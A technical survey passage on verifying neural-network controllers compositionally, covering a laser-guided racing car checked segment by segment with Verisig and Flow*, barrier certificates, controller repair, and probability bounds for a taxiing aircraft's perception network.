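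The region is narrow partly because the algorithm searches for the smallest consistent boxes, and the controller may well handle other states too. When Ivanov and colleagues trained controllers that received the car's exact position and heading instead of laser readings, the entry window was wider, at 30 centimetres, but the permitted range of headings was still only about 0.3 degrees to either side.

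The certificate covers only a car that starts inside the entry region. The limit on heading means that the front and back of the 45-centimetre car must line up with the corridor to within 2 millimetres. A car that starts from rest is also excluded, because under the equations of motion it comes within 1% of the required 2.4 metres per second after 2.8 seconds but never reaches that speed exactly. Such a car may still drive well, but the certificate does not cover it. Adding slower speeds to the initial states would include it, but would also enlarge the entry regions and make the component checks harder.

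Ivanov and colleagues went through the whole procedure three or four times, with different reward functions, before they could verify the controller. The earlier failures do not make the proof less valid, whereas in a statistical test one of several attempts might pass by luck. The retries do show that the method still needed human judgement, because a failed search does not show which reward to change.

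### One network or several

The alternative is to train a single network on a whole track. Ivanov and colleagues tried this for the laser-guided car, using networks with two layers of 64, 128 or 256 neurons, but none safely completed a lap. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have succeeded. The component networks trained quickly and stably on the same track.

Later results support that caution. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024) compares three reward functions for single networks that drive the same type of car on scaled-down Formula 1 circuits. Networks rewarded for progress along the track finished few laps, while those rewarded for imitating a conventional racing planner did much better. The imitating networks trained on the Monaco circuit finished every test lap on all four circuits. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing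 Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues trained one network with 256-neuron layers on 24 tracks. The network then raced on a simulated track it had not trained on and on a physical track, where the team lowered the top speed from 2 to 1.5 metres per second because of steering delays.

The simulators, speeds and inputs differ from those of 2021, so the results are not directly comparable, but a single network can learn to drive whole tracks. The proof is the stronger reason for working with components. The proof rule does not require separate networks, so an analyst could check a single network on each of the five segments. But separate networks can be smaller, which makes these checks easier, and an engineer can adjust the reward for one kind of turn without retraining the network for the other.

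### Training against the worst sequence

Designing rewards by hand takes time and expertise. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this work by turning the training into a game between an agent, which steers the car, and an adversary, which picks the next component whenever the car completes one. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the adversary loses whatever the agent gains. The agent receives a bonus for completing a component and a penalty that grows with the car's distance from the centre of the exit region.

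Let V(s, σ) be the highest expected reward that the agent can secure from state s in component σ, whatever components the adversary picks later. Inside a component, the agent chooses the best action a:

V(s, σ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′, σ) ]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. At the end of a component, the adversary chooses the worst continuation σ′:

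V(s, σ) = min over σ′ of V(s′, σ′)

where s′ is the same physical state in the new component's coordinates. The value of finishing a component therefore depends on how well the car can drive the hardest component that might follow.

Suppose a car can leave a turn either in the middle of the lane or near the wall. From the middle, its future reward is 9 if a straight follows and 8 if a left turn follows. From near the wall, its future reward is 10 if a straight follows and 2 if a left turn follows. If 90% of the next components are straights, leaving near the wall has a higher average reward, 9.2 compared with 8.9. The adversary would choose a left turn in either case, which gives a reward of 2 from near the wall and 8 from the middle. The agent therefore learns to finish in the middle without a hand-written reward for doing so.

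Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the reward the agent secures in the game is a lower bound on its expected reward for the worst sequence. It can be lower than the true figure because the adversary reacts to how the car left each component, whereas a track built in advance cannot. They also prove that a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the best strategy if there are finitely many states and actions. A car has infinitely many states, so they developed two further algorithms for which they have no such guarantee:

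- **ROSAC** drives long sequences of components. It usually picks the next component with the lowest estimated value and sometimes picks one at random.
- **AROSAC** trains the component networks in parallel, using value estimates from the previous round. It collects the states in which the car finishes components and uses them as starting states in the next round.

The researchers tested ROSAC and AROSAC in two simulated environments. In one, a robot crosses up to five identical rooms, each with three exits and some obstacles. In the other, a racing car drives through up to 25 segments. They chose the test sequences either at random or with a program that searches for sequences on which the controller fails. ROSAC performed best and AROSAC second, ahead of four other training methods.

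Two of those methods trained each component only to reach its own goal, and neither could complete long sequences. One of them included states where earlier components had ended among its starting states, but some of those states made the next component very hard. In the rooms, for example, the robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, from which it struggled to reach the right-hand exit of the next room. The preceding component has to end in a better state, and the game gives it an incentive to do so.

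Random sequences and searched sequences gave similar results. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of components, which makes hard combinations common. In a family where failures are rarer, such as the simplified car that crashes only after nine left turns in a row, a controller would probably score much better on random sequences than on searched ones.

The method improves the controller but does not prove that it is safe. It maximises an *expected* reward, which can be high even if a few runs end in a crash. The values that guide the adversary are estimates from neural networks. The experiments also assume that the car can detect when it has finished a segment, so they leave out the mode predictor's mistakes. To obtain a certificate, an analyst would still have to find entry and exit regions for the trained controller and check every component.

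### Reliable hand-overs between learned skills

The same difficulty arises when a robot arm performs learned skills in sequence, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. *LodeStar* (2025) describes "hand-off" failures, in which one skill ends in a state that the next cannot handle. Researchers have tried to prevent these failures by training the next skill on a wider range of starting states, by changing how the previous skill ends, or by adding a short transition skill between the two.

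Learned skills can fail in sequence even when their stated conditions match. In *Composing Option Sequences by Adaptation*, Meehan, Rademacher and colleagues (2024) put five learned skills into a new order for a pick-and-place task. The sequence was unlikely to succeed, although each skill's stated end condition matched the start condition of the next. Their remedies use the states in which skills actually start and end, retraining either the later skill to start where the earlier one ends or the earlier skill to end near the centre of the later one's starting states.

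Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, measured how much reliability such training preserves. They trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it, and started each later skill from states in which the previous one had succeeded. The skills lost little when combined:

| Skill | Success alone | Success in the chain, given that earlier skills succeeded |
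|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Grasp | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Lift | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The whole chain succeeded in 85.8% of trials. A single network trained on the complete task reached 91.4% on average, but it needed about 292,000 training steps instead of 195,000, and one of its 15 training runs produced a controller that never succeeded.

Changing the end of a skill can matter more on a physical robot. *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the trained networks. Near the end of a skill, the system generates several possible continuations and executes the one that leads closest to the starting states on which the next skill was trained. Over three tasks with a robot hand, this raised the average success rate from 5% to 27%. Multiplying the success rates of the separate skills gives 30%, so most of the remaining failures came from the skills themselves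 rather than the hand-overs. These percentages are rough because each task had only 20 trials.

*Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares where a skill should work with where it does, in terms close to those of the proof rule. A skill's *applicability region* contains the states from which it should work according to its description, and its *success region* contains the states from which it succeeds with high probability. The description is faithful if the applicability region lies inside the success region. The paper's system writes such descriptions after a few trial runs from demonstrated starting states, and it solved 8 of 16 new combinations of skills. For the racing car, the entry region is the applicability region, and the component check has to prove that the car succeeds from every state in it.

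## Checking one component with the neural network in the loop

The search for regions tests one state at a time, but the component check has to cover every state in the entry region. A verification tool therefore follows the whole region at once. It computes all the laser readings the car could receive, all the steering angles the networks could output in response, and all the places the car could be a tenth of a second later. It repeats this until the car leaves the segment. For the racing car, Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, which rewrites the neural networks as differential equations, and Flow*, which computes an over-approximation of the states that the networks and the car can reach together.

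### Rewriting the network as a hybrid system

Flow* analyses hybrid automata but does not accept neural networks as input. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, showed how to turn a network into a hybrid automaton. Their method applies to networks built from smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which the racing car's networks use. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x and outputs tanh(x). Let g(t) = tanh(tx), where t runs from 0 to 1. This function satisfies

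dg/dt = x(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = tanh(x).

A program can therefore compute the neuron's output by starting g at 0 and following the equation for one unit of time. If x = 0.5, for example, g rises from 0 to 0.462, which is tanh(0.5). If x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the solutions end between 0.380 and 0.537, so a tool that encloses all the solutions also encloses all the neuron's outputs. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), satisfies a similar equation, dg/dt = xg(1 − g), starting from g = 1/2.

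One control step of the racing car then takes the following form:

1. The automaton computes the laser readings from the car's state, and from them the weighted sum x for every neuron in the first layer.
2. The values g of all neurons in the layer follow their equations for one unit of time.
3. An instant switch computes the weighted sums for the next layer and resets g to 0. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the last layer.
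4. The automaton switches to the car's own equations and follows them for 0.1 seconds with the new steering angle.

The time in step 2 exists only for the calculation, so the car's variables stay constant during that step. Every layer reuses the same variables, one x and one g for each neuron. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. For example, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and an output layer give four modes and 128 variables.

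Ivanov and colleagues found that Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers in the network. They compared Verisig with encoding the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding was faster for small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers.

Verisig can only prove that something bad never happens, but the component check also requires the car to reach the exit region. Ivanov and colleagues therefore set a deadline for each segment and counted it as a violation if the car had not reached the exit region by then.

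### Why the computed set grows

The translation into differential equations is exact, but over-approximation arises when Flow* encloses their solutions. Suppose a controller halves the car's offset e from the centre line at every step, so that the new offset is e − 0.5e. If e can lie anywhere in [−0.2, 0.2] metres, the new offset lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. A tool that stores only ranges computes [−0.2, 0.2] − [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.3, 0.3], because it does not record that both terms come from the same e. It combines a car on the far left with the correction meant for a car on the far right. After ten steps, its range extends 11.5 metres to each side, although the true offset is at most 0.2 millimetres.

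Flow* reduces this problem by using *Taylor models*, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a range for the polynomial's error. In the example the polynomial is 0.5e, so the two terms combine correctly. But tanh and the car's equations are not polynomials, so every step leaves some error, and Flow* tracks only its range. That error can then grow as the ranges did in the example, and it grows faster if the network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. Ivanov and colleagues observed this on 120-degree turns, where the controller has to steer more sharply.

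Starting from a smaller region keeps the remainder small. For example, a straight line drawn between two points of the curve y = x² misses the curve by up to w²/4, where w is the horizontal distance between the points, so halving w cuts the maximum error to a quarter. The drawback is the number of smaller regions, since halving a region in each of four dimensions produces 16.

Ivanov and colleagues had to split only two dimensions, because the entry region fixes the speed and allows headings within about a third of a degree. For each turn, they cut the region into 1,000 boxes measuring 5 by 5 millimetres, with 20 across the track and 50 along it. Flow* can check the boxes in parallel, and the turn passes if every box passes.

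### Laser rays that may hit different walls

The laser model adds a different difficulty because the formula for a ray's reading changes when the ray meets a different wall. On a straight, a ray that meets the right wall returns d/cos β, where d is the car's distance from the wall and β is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall. A car 0.7 metres from the wall gets a reading of 1.4 metres from a ray at 60 degrees. Near a corner, a ray that just hits the inner wall may return one metre, while a ray that just misses it may travel several metres further.

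If the ray hits the wall from some states in a set and misses it from others, no single formula covers the set. The tool splits the set and follows each part as a separate *branch*, which can split again at the next step. With 21 rays and two possible walls for each, a single step could in principle produce 2²¹ = 2,097,152 cases, although the geometry rules out most of them. The mode predictor also creates branches. If its output could be "straight" for some states in the set and "left turn" for others, the tool has to follow both.

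This is why Ivanov and colleagues gave the car 21 rays instead of the 1,081 of the real scanner. A box produced between 7 and 15 branches on average, depending on the turn. The 120-degree turns produced the most because they have more open space where rays can reach different walls. Some boxes produced more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours to verify.

### The delay between two samples

The proof rule switches to the new component when the car crosses the join. But the controller samples the laser only every 0.1 seconds, so it may receive its first readings from the new segment up to 0.1 seconds late. The car travels up to 24 centimetres in that time, still following a command computed in the old segment.

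Ivanov and colleagues accounted for the delay by enlarging the entry region by 25 centimetres along the track. The car can then be anywhere in this stretch when the controller takes its first sample in the new segment. Without the delay, every car would start exactly at the join, and the 20 boxes across the track would be enough. They ran the check both ways to measure the difference:

| Turn | Hours per box, with delay | Total for 1,000 boxes | Hours per box, without delay | Total for 20 boxes |
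|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 5.80 | 5,800 | 2.18 | 44 |
| 90° left | 7.08 | 7,080 | 2.38 | 48 |
| 120° right | 12.22 | 12,220 | 2.97 | 59 |
| 120° left | 11.41 | 11,410 | 2.87 | 57 |
| All four | | 36,510 | | 208 |

Including the delay made the check take about 175 times as much computation. It requires 50 times as many boxes, and each box takes longer because the car's position along the track is also uncertain. The 36,510 hours of computation would take 19 days on the 80-core machine that Ivanov and colleagues used, with every core busy. Only the version with the delay applies to a controller that samples ten times a second.

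Left and right turns needed separate checks because the mode predictor may detect a left turn slightly earlier or later than a right turn, even though the steering is symmetric by construction.

Flow* spent only about 5% of the time on the neural networks and the rest on the other parts of the closed loop. Speeding up the network calculations would therefore hardly shorten the check, though tighter bounds on the networks' outputs might help by reducing the number of branches.

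The controllers that received the car's exact position and heading took far less time to verify. Their networks had 16 neurons per layer, and verifying them required no laser model. Each turn was covered with 24 boxes of 5 by 6 centimetres, and each box took less than five minutes to verify. A box for the laser-guided car took 80 to 150 times as long and covered less than a hundredth of the area.

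### Straights of any length

A straight may have any length above a minimum, so no fixed deadline covers all straights. An alternative is to find a set of lateral positions, headings and speeds that the car never leaves, but Ivanov and colleagues found that the car can leave typical candidates for such a set. For example, a car at the right-hand edge of the set that points 0.005 radians to the right drifts 1.2 millimetres outside it in one control step, before the steering brings it back.

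In the repeating case, Flow* checks that a car starting in the recurrent set returns to it further along the straight. In the model, the laser readings do not depend on the car's distance along the straight, so a check from one starting point applies everywhere on it.

The sampling delay adds no boxes for the straight, for the same reason. The base case needed 20 boxes, at 0.93 hours each, and the repeating case needed one run of about two and a half minutes. The straight therefore took much less time to check than any turn.

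### Checking a single step

The repeating case succeeds because it replaces a long drive with a short one. Other methods analyze only a single control step. They look for an *inductive invariant*, a region inside the component that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave in one step. If such a region exists, the system stays safe forever, and the tool never has to enclose all the states reached over a long run.

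The difficulty lies in proving that no step leaves the region. Tools for neural networks handle large networks well but not the physics of the environment, while general solvers for arithmetic formulas have the opposite strengths. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the proof between the two. Let I be the invariant and B a *bridge*, a statement about the current state s and the network's output a. They prove two implications:

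- If s is in I and the network outputs a, then B is true of s and a.
- If B is true of s and a, then the environment's next state is in I.

The first implication involves only the network, and the second involves only the environment. The bridge has to relate the output to the state. For example, suppose a counter should run from 0 to 3 and then return to 0, and the network outputs 1 for "reset" and −1 for "add one". A bridge that only restricts the output to 1 or −1 would allow "add one" at 3, which leads to 4. The bridge must also include the fact that the output is 1 when the counter is at 3.

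Zhou and Tripakis construct the bridge automatically. Their algorithm starts with the whole invariant, computes bounds on the network's outputs over that region, and uses a solver to test whether any output within these bounds could take the system out of the invariant. If so, it halves the region along each dimension and repeats the test on the pieces. It stops when every piece passes, or when it finds a piece from which every step leaves the invariant.

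The experiments used a point that a network steers through a plane, moving it by 0.1 times the network's output at each step. A single combined check took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons, took 20 minutes for two layers of 56, and exceeded the one-hour limit for every larger network. The divided check took at most 5.2 seconds, even for two layers of 1,024 neurons or with random noise in the motion. For one of the networks, it showed that the proposed region was not invariant.

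These networks are much larger than the racing car's, but the environment is much simpler. One line of arithmetic describes a step of the point's motion, whereas a step of the car involves 21 laser readings and a tenth of a second of curved motion. A person also has to supply the invariant. The method proves only safety, so a component check would still need a separate proof that the car reaches the exit.

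### Certificates for safety and progress

A *Lyapunov barrier certificate* proves both properties with one function. It assigns a number V to every state, and V has to satisfy three conditions for some constants α > β and ε > 0:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

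The system cannot become unsafe before it reaches the goal, because V would have to rise from β to α. It must eventually reach the goal, because V has a lower limit and cannot keep falling by ε. For a segment of the racetrack, the goal would be the exit region, and the unsafe states would include the walls and any part of the segment's end outside that region.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, represent V by a second neural network and train it together with the controller. A verifier then searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, training continues with additional examples from nearby, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no violation. The method therefore produces a controller along with its certificate and may change an already trained controller.

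The test case is a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it approaches. In simulations, most of the controllers took 50 steps or more to dock, so following the network through a complete docking would take a lot of computation. However, a single certificate worked only for small starting areas. Two of five attempts succeeded within 12 hours for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction, and none succeeded for positions up to 4 metres.

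A sequence of certificates covered much greater distances. Mandal and colleagues first certified a controller for positions within 3 metres, then trained a second to bring the spacecraft from within 5 metres into the first one's region, and continued outwards to 7, 9 and 11 metres. The five stages took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. The controllers had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificates had two of 30. Each controller hands over to the next, as at a join, but always in the same order, so the certificates do not have to fit together in every combination.

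### Controllers that steer from camera images

A laser reading has a simple formula, but a camera image may have thousands of pixels, and a slight movement can change all of them. If verification let every pixel vary independently, it would cover vast numbers of images that no camera could produce. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead describes how the objects in the image move.

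One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The first link rotates about a fixed point by an angle θ₁. The second rotates by an angle θ₂ and also moves with the end of the first. If each angle lies within a few degrees, the method works as follows:

1. For each link separately, it bounds the brightness of every pixel from above and below by linear functions of the link's rotation and displacement.
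2. It combines the links and the background into bounds on the complete image, taking into account which object covers which.
3. It passes these bounds through the network to obtain a range of actions, and through the equations of motion to obtain a range for the next state.

The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, which is 30,000 input numbers compared with 21 for the racing car. Bounding the images for one time step took from 0.12 seconds for a pendulum at 10 by 10 pixels to 26.2 seconds for Acrobot at 100 by 100. The ranges remained useful for several steps but widened with each one. They widened fastest for the second link of Acrobot at the highest resolution.

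These experiments covered far fewer steps than the racing car needs to complete a turn. The method also requires a scene made up of known objects whose appearance depends only on the state. Simulated images meet this condition, but street photographs do not, because the light changes and some objects are unfamiliar.

### What current tools can handle

Tools can check much larger networks in isolation than in a closed loop, where errors accumulate from step to step. The annual competition VNN-COMP compares tools on questions such as whether a classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of an image. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists image classifiers among the benchmarks that the tool CORA attempted. CORA and another tool, NNV, can also analyse a network that controls a moving system. NNV's entry in *The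 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) covers several other types of network too.

In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett still described scalability as "the central obstacle", writing that the best tools could not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in practical autonomous systems. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), Xu, Serry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about systems with many state variables and long horizons. They used reachable sets to guide the training of a controller and settled for a statistical guarantee on the result.

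The spacecraft from the previous example is also a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for closed loops. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that no 2025 entry certified the spacecraft for the full set of starting states, although the task covered only 40 steps. Their method followed it for more than 850 steps, but with a type of controller that is easier to analyse.

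| Work | Largest controller | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | hidden layers of at most 64 neurons, 21 laser readings | one segment at a time |
| Zhou and Tripakis | two layers of 1,024 neurons, position in a plane | unlimited, safety only |
| Mandal and colleagues | two layers of 20 neurons, position and velocity | until docking |
| Estornell and colleagues | six layers, 100 × 100 colour image | several steps |
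| Kresse and colleagues | circuit with one action for each cell of a grid | more than 850 steps, until docking |

No entry in the table combines a large network, rich sensor data and a long horizon. Compositional verification reduces only the horizon, because each check needs to run only to the end of one component.

Akinwande and colleagues try to extend the methods for isolated networks to the closed loop. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, treats all time steps as one large network, with the equations of motion as additional layers. It computes linear upper and lower bounds for the whole network and preserves dependencies between steps that simple ranges lose.

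If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER divides the problem into cases. For a neuron that outputs max(0, x), where x lies between −1 and 1, the best linear upper bound is (x + 1)/2, which is too high by 0.5 at x = 0. If CLIPPER treats negative and positive x separately, the neuron is exactly linear in each case. CLIPPER can also divide the range of a state variable to tighten the bounds on the motion, and it processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

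CLIPPER's model represents the system only at discrete time steps, so the proof does not cover the motion between them. The racing car travels 24 centimetres between two samples and could clip a corner in that interval. Flow* encloses the continuous motion and would detect such a collision.

### Repairing a controller after a failed check

A component check can fail for several reasons. If the over-approximation is too large, smaller boxes may fix the problem. If the region is slightly too small to absorb the error, enlarging it may help. If the controller actually hits a wall, it has to change. Retraining it can introduce new failures, because changing a network's weights may affect its output everywhere.

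Blocking the last action before the crash is often not enough. A car that approaches the vehicle in front at a relative speed of 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is only 5 metres, every available action leads to a crash, and the mistake happened earlier. Kresse and colleagues therefore developed ReachECO, an algorithm that uses the failed check to find out where the controller should have acted differently:

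1. It follows boxes of states forward, one control step at a time, until some box could reach an unsafe state.
2. It tries other actions for that box. If none avoids the danger, it goes back one step and looks for an action from which the system can stay safe for two steps, then goes back further if necessary.
3. Once it has found a remedy for every failure, it chooses new actions that satisfy all the remedies together and stay close to the original ones.
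4. It resumes the forward check from the earliest step that the changes affect.

ReachECO requires a controller that divides the state space into cells and has one fixed action for each, so changing the action in one cell doesn't affect the others. Kresse and colleagues proved that the algorithm always stops, and that any controller it returns as repaired has passed the check. However, it may stop without an answer.

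One test of ReachECO used a simulated car that has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the check failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the controller after 42 seconds. The simulated runs had hardly ever entered some of these cells. Either the runs missed a rare danger or the over-approximation produced a false alarm, and the result does not show which.

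Certifying each of the three controllers for the docking spacecraft took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. One needed no changes. Another, which had been safe in 75.9% of simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

Going back many steps is slow, because the number of possible continuations multiplies. On a cruise-control task, the repair took 163 seconds on average when the algorithm had no record of hopeless states. Recording them as it found them reduced this to 29 seconds, and starting with a complete record reduced it to 3 seconds. All three tasks had few state variables, and none used a laser scanner or camera.

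A local repair also suits a compositional proof better than retraining does, because the check of another component remains valid if none of the states it covers lies in a changed cell. The controller still acts as before in those states. The advantage would be smaller for the racing car, whose controller receives laser readings instead of positions. The cells would have to divide up the readings, and the same readings can occur on different segments, so a repair for the sharp left turn could change how the car drives on a straight.

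## Probability bounds for sequences of unknown order and length

TaxiNet, a perception network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, is far too large for the component checks in the previous section. It has 24 layers and receives colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image. No formula describes how these images depend on the aircraft's position, because light, weather and skid marks also change them.

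Watson and colleagues therefore measure how often the network makes each kind of mistake, without analyzing its internals. The network's size then doesn't matter, but the result is a bound on the probability of failure rather than a proof about every run.

### A table in place of the network

The idea comes from Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the line. They divided the distance into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into left, straight and right, each about 23 degrees wide. An aircraft more than 8 metres from the line, or pointing more than 35 degrees away from it, has failed. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position, and counted its answers. For the heading, they obtained these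 counts:

| True heading | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Developers routinely use such a table, called a *confusion matrix*, to judge a classifier. Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet estimates "straight" with probability 67.5% (4,748/7,035), "left" with probability 30.4% and "right" with probability 2.1%. These probabilities replace both the camera and the network in the analysis.

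This table mixes images from all lighting conditions. Watson and colleagues separated the bright images from the dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet's most common answer in bright light was the correct one, given for 964 images, and it wrongly put the heading to the left in 44. In the dark, it made that error more often than it answered correctly, by 621 images to 499.

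They therefore use one table for each *environment condition*. Let C(s, y) be the number of images taken in state s under condition e for which the network outputs the estimate y. The probability of y in state s is then

αₑ(s)(y) = C(s, y) / (total of row s).

The estimate does not have to describe the whole state, so the method also works for a network that estimates only the heading. For the racing car, the environment conditions are the types of track segment, so each component has its own table.

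### From the table to a Markov chain

The controller and the motion of the aircraft follow exact rules. If the controller g turns an estimate y into a command g(y), and the dynamics f turn the state s and that command into a next state, then the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step is

Pₑ(s, s′) = sum of αₑ(s)(y) over all estimates y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, for instance, an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight should continue straight ahead. If TaxiNet wrongly estimates that the heading is to the left, the controller turns right. The model treats errors in distance and heading as independent. Summing over all combinations of estimates gives a 61% probability that the aircraft continues straight, 27% that it swings right and 12% that it swings left. Each swing moves the aircraft one band sideways and changes its heading, so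 the next step starts from a different row of the table.

The result is a *Markov chain*, a system that moves at random among finitely many states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The taxiing system has 5 × 3 = 15 ordinary states and one failure state, which it cannot leave once it enters.

### Scenario summaries

Watson and colleagues define a *scenario* as an environment condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps H, such as 20 steps in bright light. To combine scenarios, an analyst needs to know only how likely the system is to fail during each one and where it is at the end. The *scenario summary* (A, b) contains this information:

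- A(s, s′) is the probability that a system starting in s survives the scenario and ends in s′.
- b(s) is the probability that a system starting in s fails at some point during the scenario.

To get A and b, raise the matrix Pₑ of one-step probabilities to the power H, then separate the column for the failure state, which is b, from the rest, which is A. If the row vector x contains the probability of each starting state, then x·b is the failure probability and xA contains the probabilities of the end states. The entries of xA add up to 1 − x·b because they leave out the runs that failed.

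Suppose a second scenario follows the first. A run that survives both must go from its starting state to some intermediate state and from there to its end state. Adding up over all intermediate states gives the matrix product A₁A₂. A run that fails does so either in the first scenario, with probability b₁, or in the second after surviving the first, with probability A₁b₂. The summary of the two scenarios together is therefore

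(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

Watson and colleagues illustrate summaries with a system that has two ordinary states. One scenario, started in state 1, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, in state 2 with 0.2 and in failure with 0.2. Started in state 2, it ends in state 1 with probability 0.2, in state 2 with 0.7 and in failure with 0.1. Running the scenario twice from state 1 gives a failure probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the same calculation from state 2 gives 0.21.

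For a known sequence, the calculation is exact. If linear inequalities describe the set of possible starting distributions, a linear program finds the one with the highest failure probability x·b. If a tolerable failure probability ε is given instead, the inequality x·b ≤ ε describes all the starting distributions that keep the failure probability within ε.

The summaries only have to be computed once. On a laptop, this took Watson and colleagues 80 seconds for the taxiing system and 361 seconds for the racing car, after which they could combine the summaries into any sequence with minimal extra computation. By comparison, PRISM, a standard tool for analysing Markov chains, took 482 seconds to analyse one sequence of 64 bright scenarios as a single system.

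### A bound for any order

If the sequence is unknown, there is no single summary to compute, so Watson and colleagues use an induction like the one in the proof rule for entry regions, but with a condition φ on *distributions* of states instead of a region. For example, φ could require that the car is in the middle of the lane with a probability of at least 90%.

The notation {φ} C {ψ} {ε} means that if the starting distribution satisfies φ, then the scenario C fails with probability at most ε, and the distribution of the surviving runs satisfies ψ. That distribution is xA/(1 − x·b), where dividing by 1 − x·b makes the probabilities add up to 1.

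Now suppose that {φ} C {φ} {ε} is true for every component C, with the same φ and ε. The system starts in a distribution that satisfies φ, so it survives the first component with probability at least 1 − ε. The survivors again satisfy φ, so whichever component comes next, at least a fraction 1 − ε of them survive that one too. After k components, the probability of survival is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the probability of failure is at most

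1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The argument holds for any order of the components, provided the order does not depend on the car's state. The rule for entry regions does not have this restriction. Suppose one component fails with probability 20% from state 1 and never from state 2, and another does the reverse. If both states are equally likely, each component fails with probability 10%. But an opponent who can see the state would always pick the worse component, raising the system's probability of failure to 20%.

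### Searching for the condition

The two-state system shows what a suitable φ looks like. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of the two states, and let φ require that neither exceed 0.7. Because they add up to 1, x₁ must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The failure probability is

0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 0.1 + 0.1x₁,

which is at most 0.17. Among the survivors, the share in state 1 is

(0.2 + 0.4x₁) / (0.9 − 0.1x₁).

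This share rises from 0.37 to 0.58 as x₁ goes from 0.3 to 0.7, so the survivors satisfy φ again and the rule applies with ε = 0.17. Watson and colleagues give ε = 0.15 for this example, which is too low because the failure probability is 0.17 at x₁ = 0.7. Their value would be correct for the stricter condition x₁ ≤ 0.5, which the survivors also preserve.

Here the bound is close to the exact failure probability from the worst permitted start. After two components, the bound is 0.311 and the exact probability is 0.301. After ten, they are 0.845 and 0.802.

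To find φ automatically, Watson and colleagues choose ε and let φ contain all distributions from which every component fails with probability at most ε. A solver then checks whether the runs that survive each component still have a distribution in φ. If they do not, Watson and colleagues try a higher ε. In the two-state system, the check first succeeds at about ε = 0.144. As a last resort, φ can contain every distribution, in which case ε is the highest failure probability of any component from any state, here 0.2.

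Low values of ε can mislead the search because the solver's check succeeds trivially when no distribution satisfies φ. In the two-state system, this happens for any ε below 0.1, since every distribution fails with a probability of at least 0.1. It also happens with TaxiNet in the dark, where even the best starting state leads to failure with probability 0.265. There, the check succeeds for values of ε up to 0.26 because φ is empty, fails from 0.27 to 0.30, and succeeds with a usable φ from 0.31 onwards.

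### An aircraft in changing light

For the taxiing system, Watson and colleagues combined two 20-step scenarios and calculated the highest failure probability under two starting conditions. In the first, the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of being centred and pointing straight. In the second, it has at least a 90% probability of being within 4.8 metres of the centreline, whatever its heading.

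| Light | Centred and straight | Within 4.8 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
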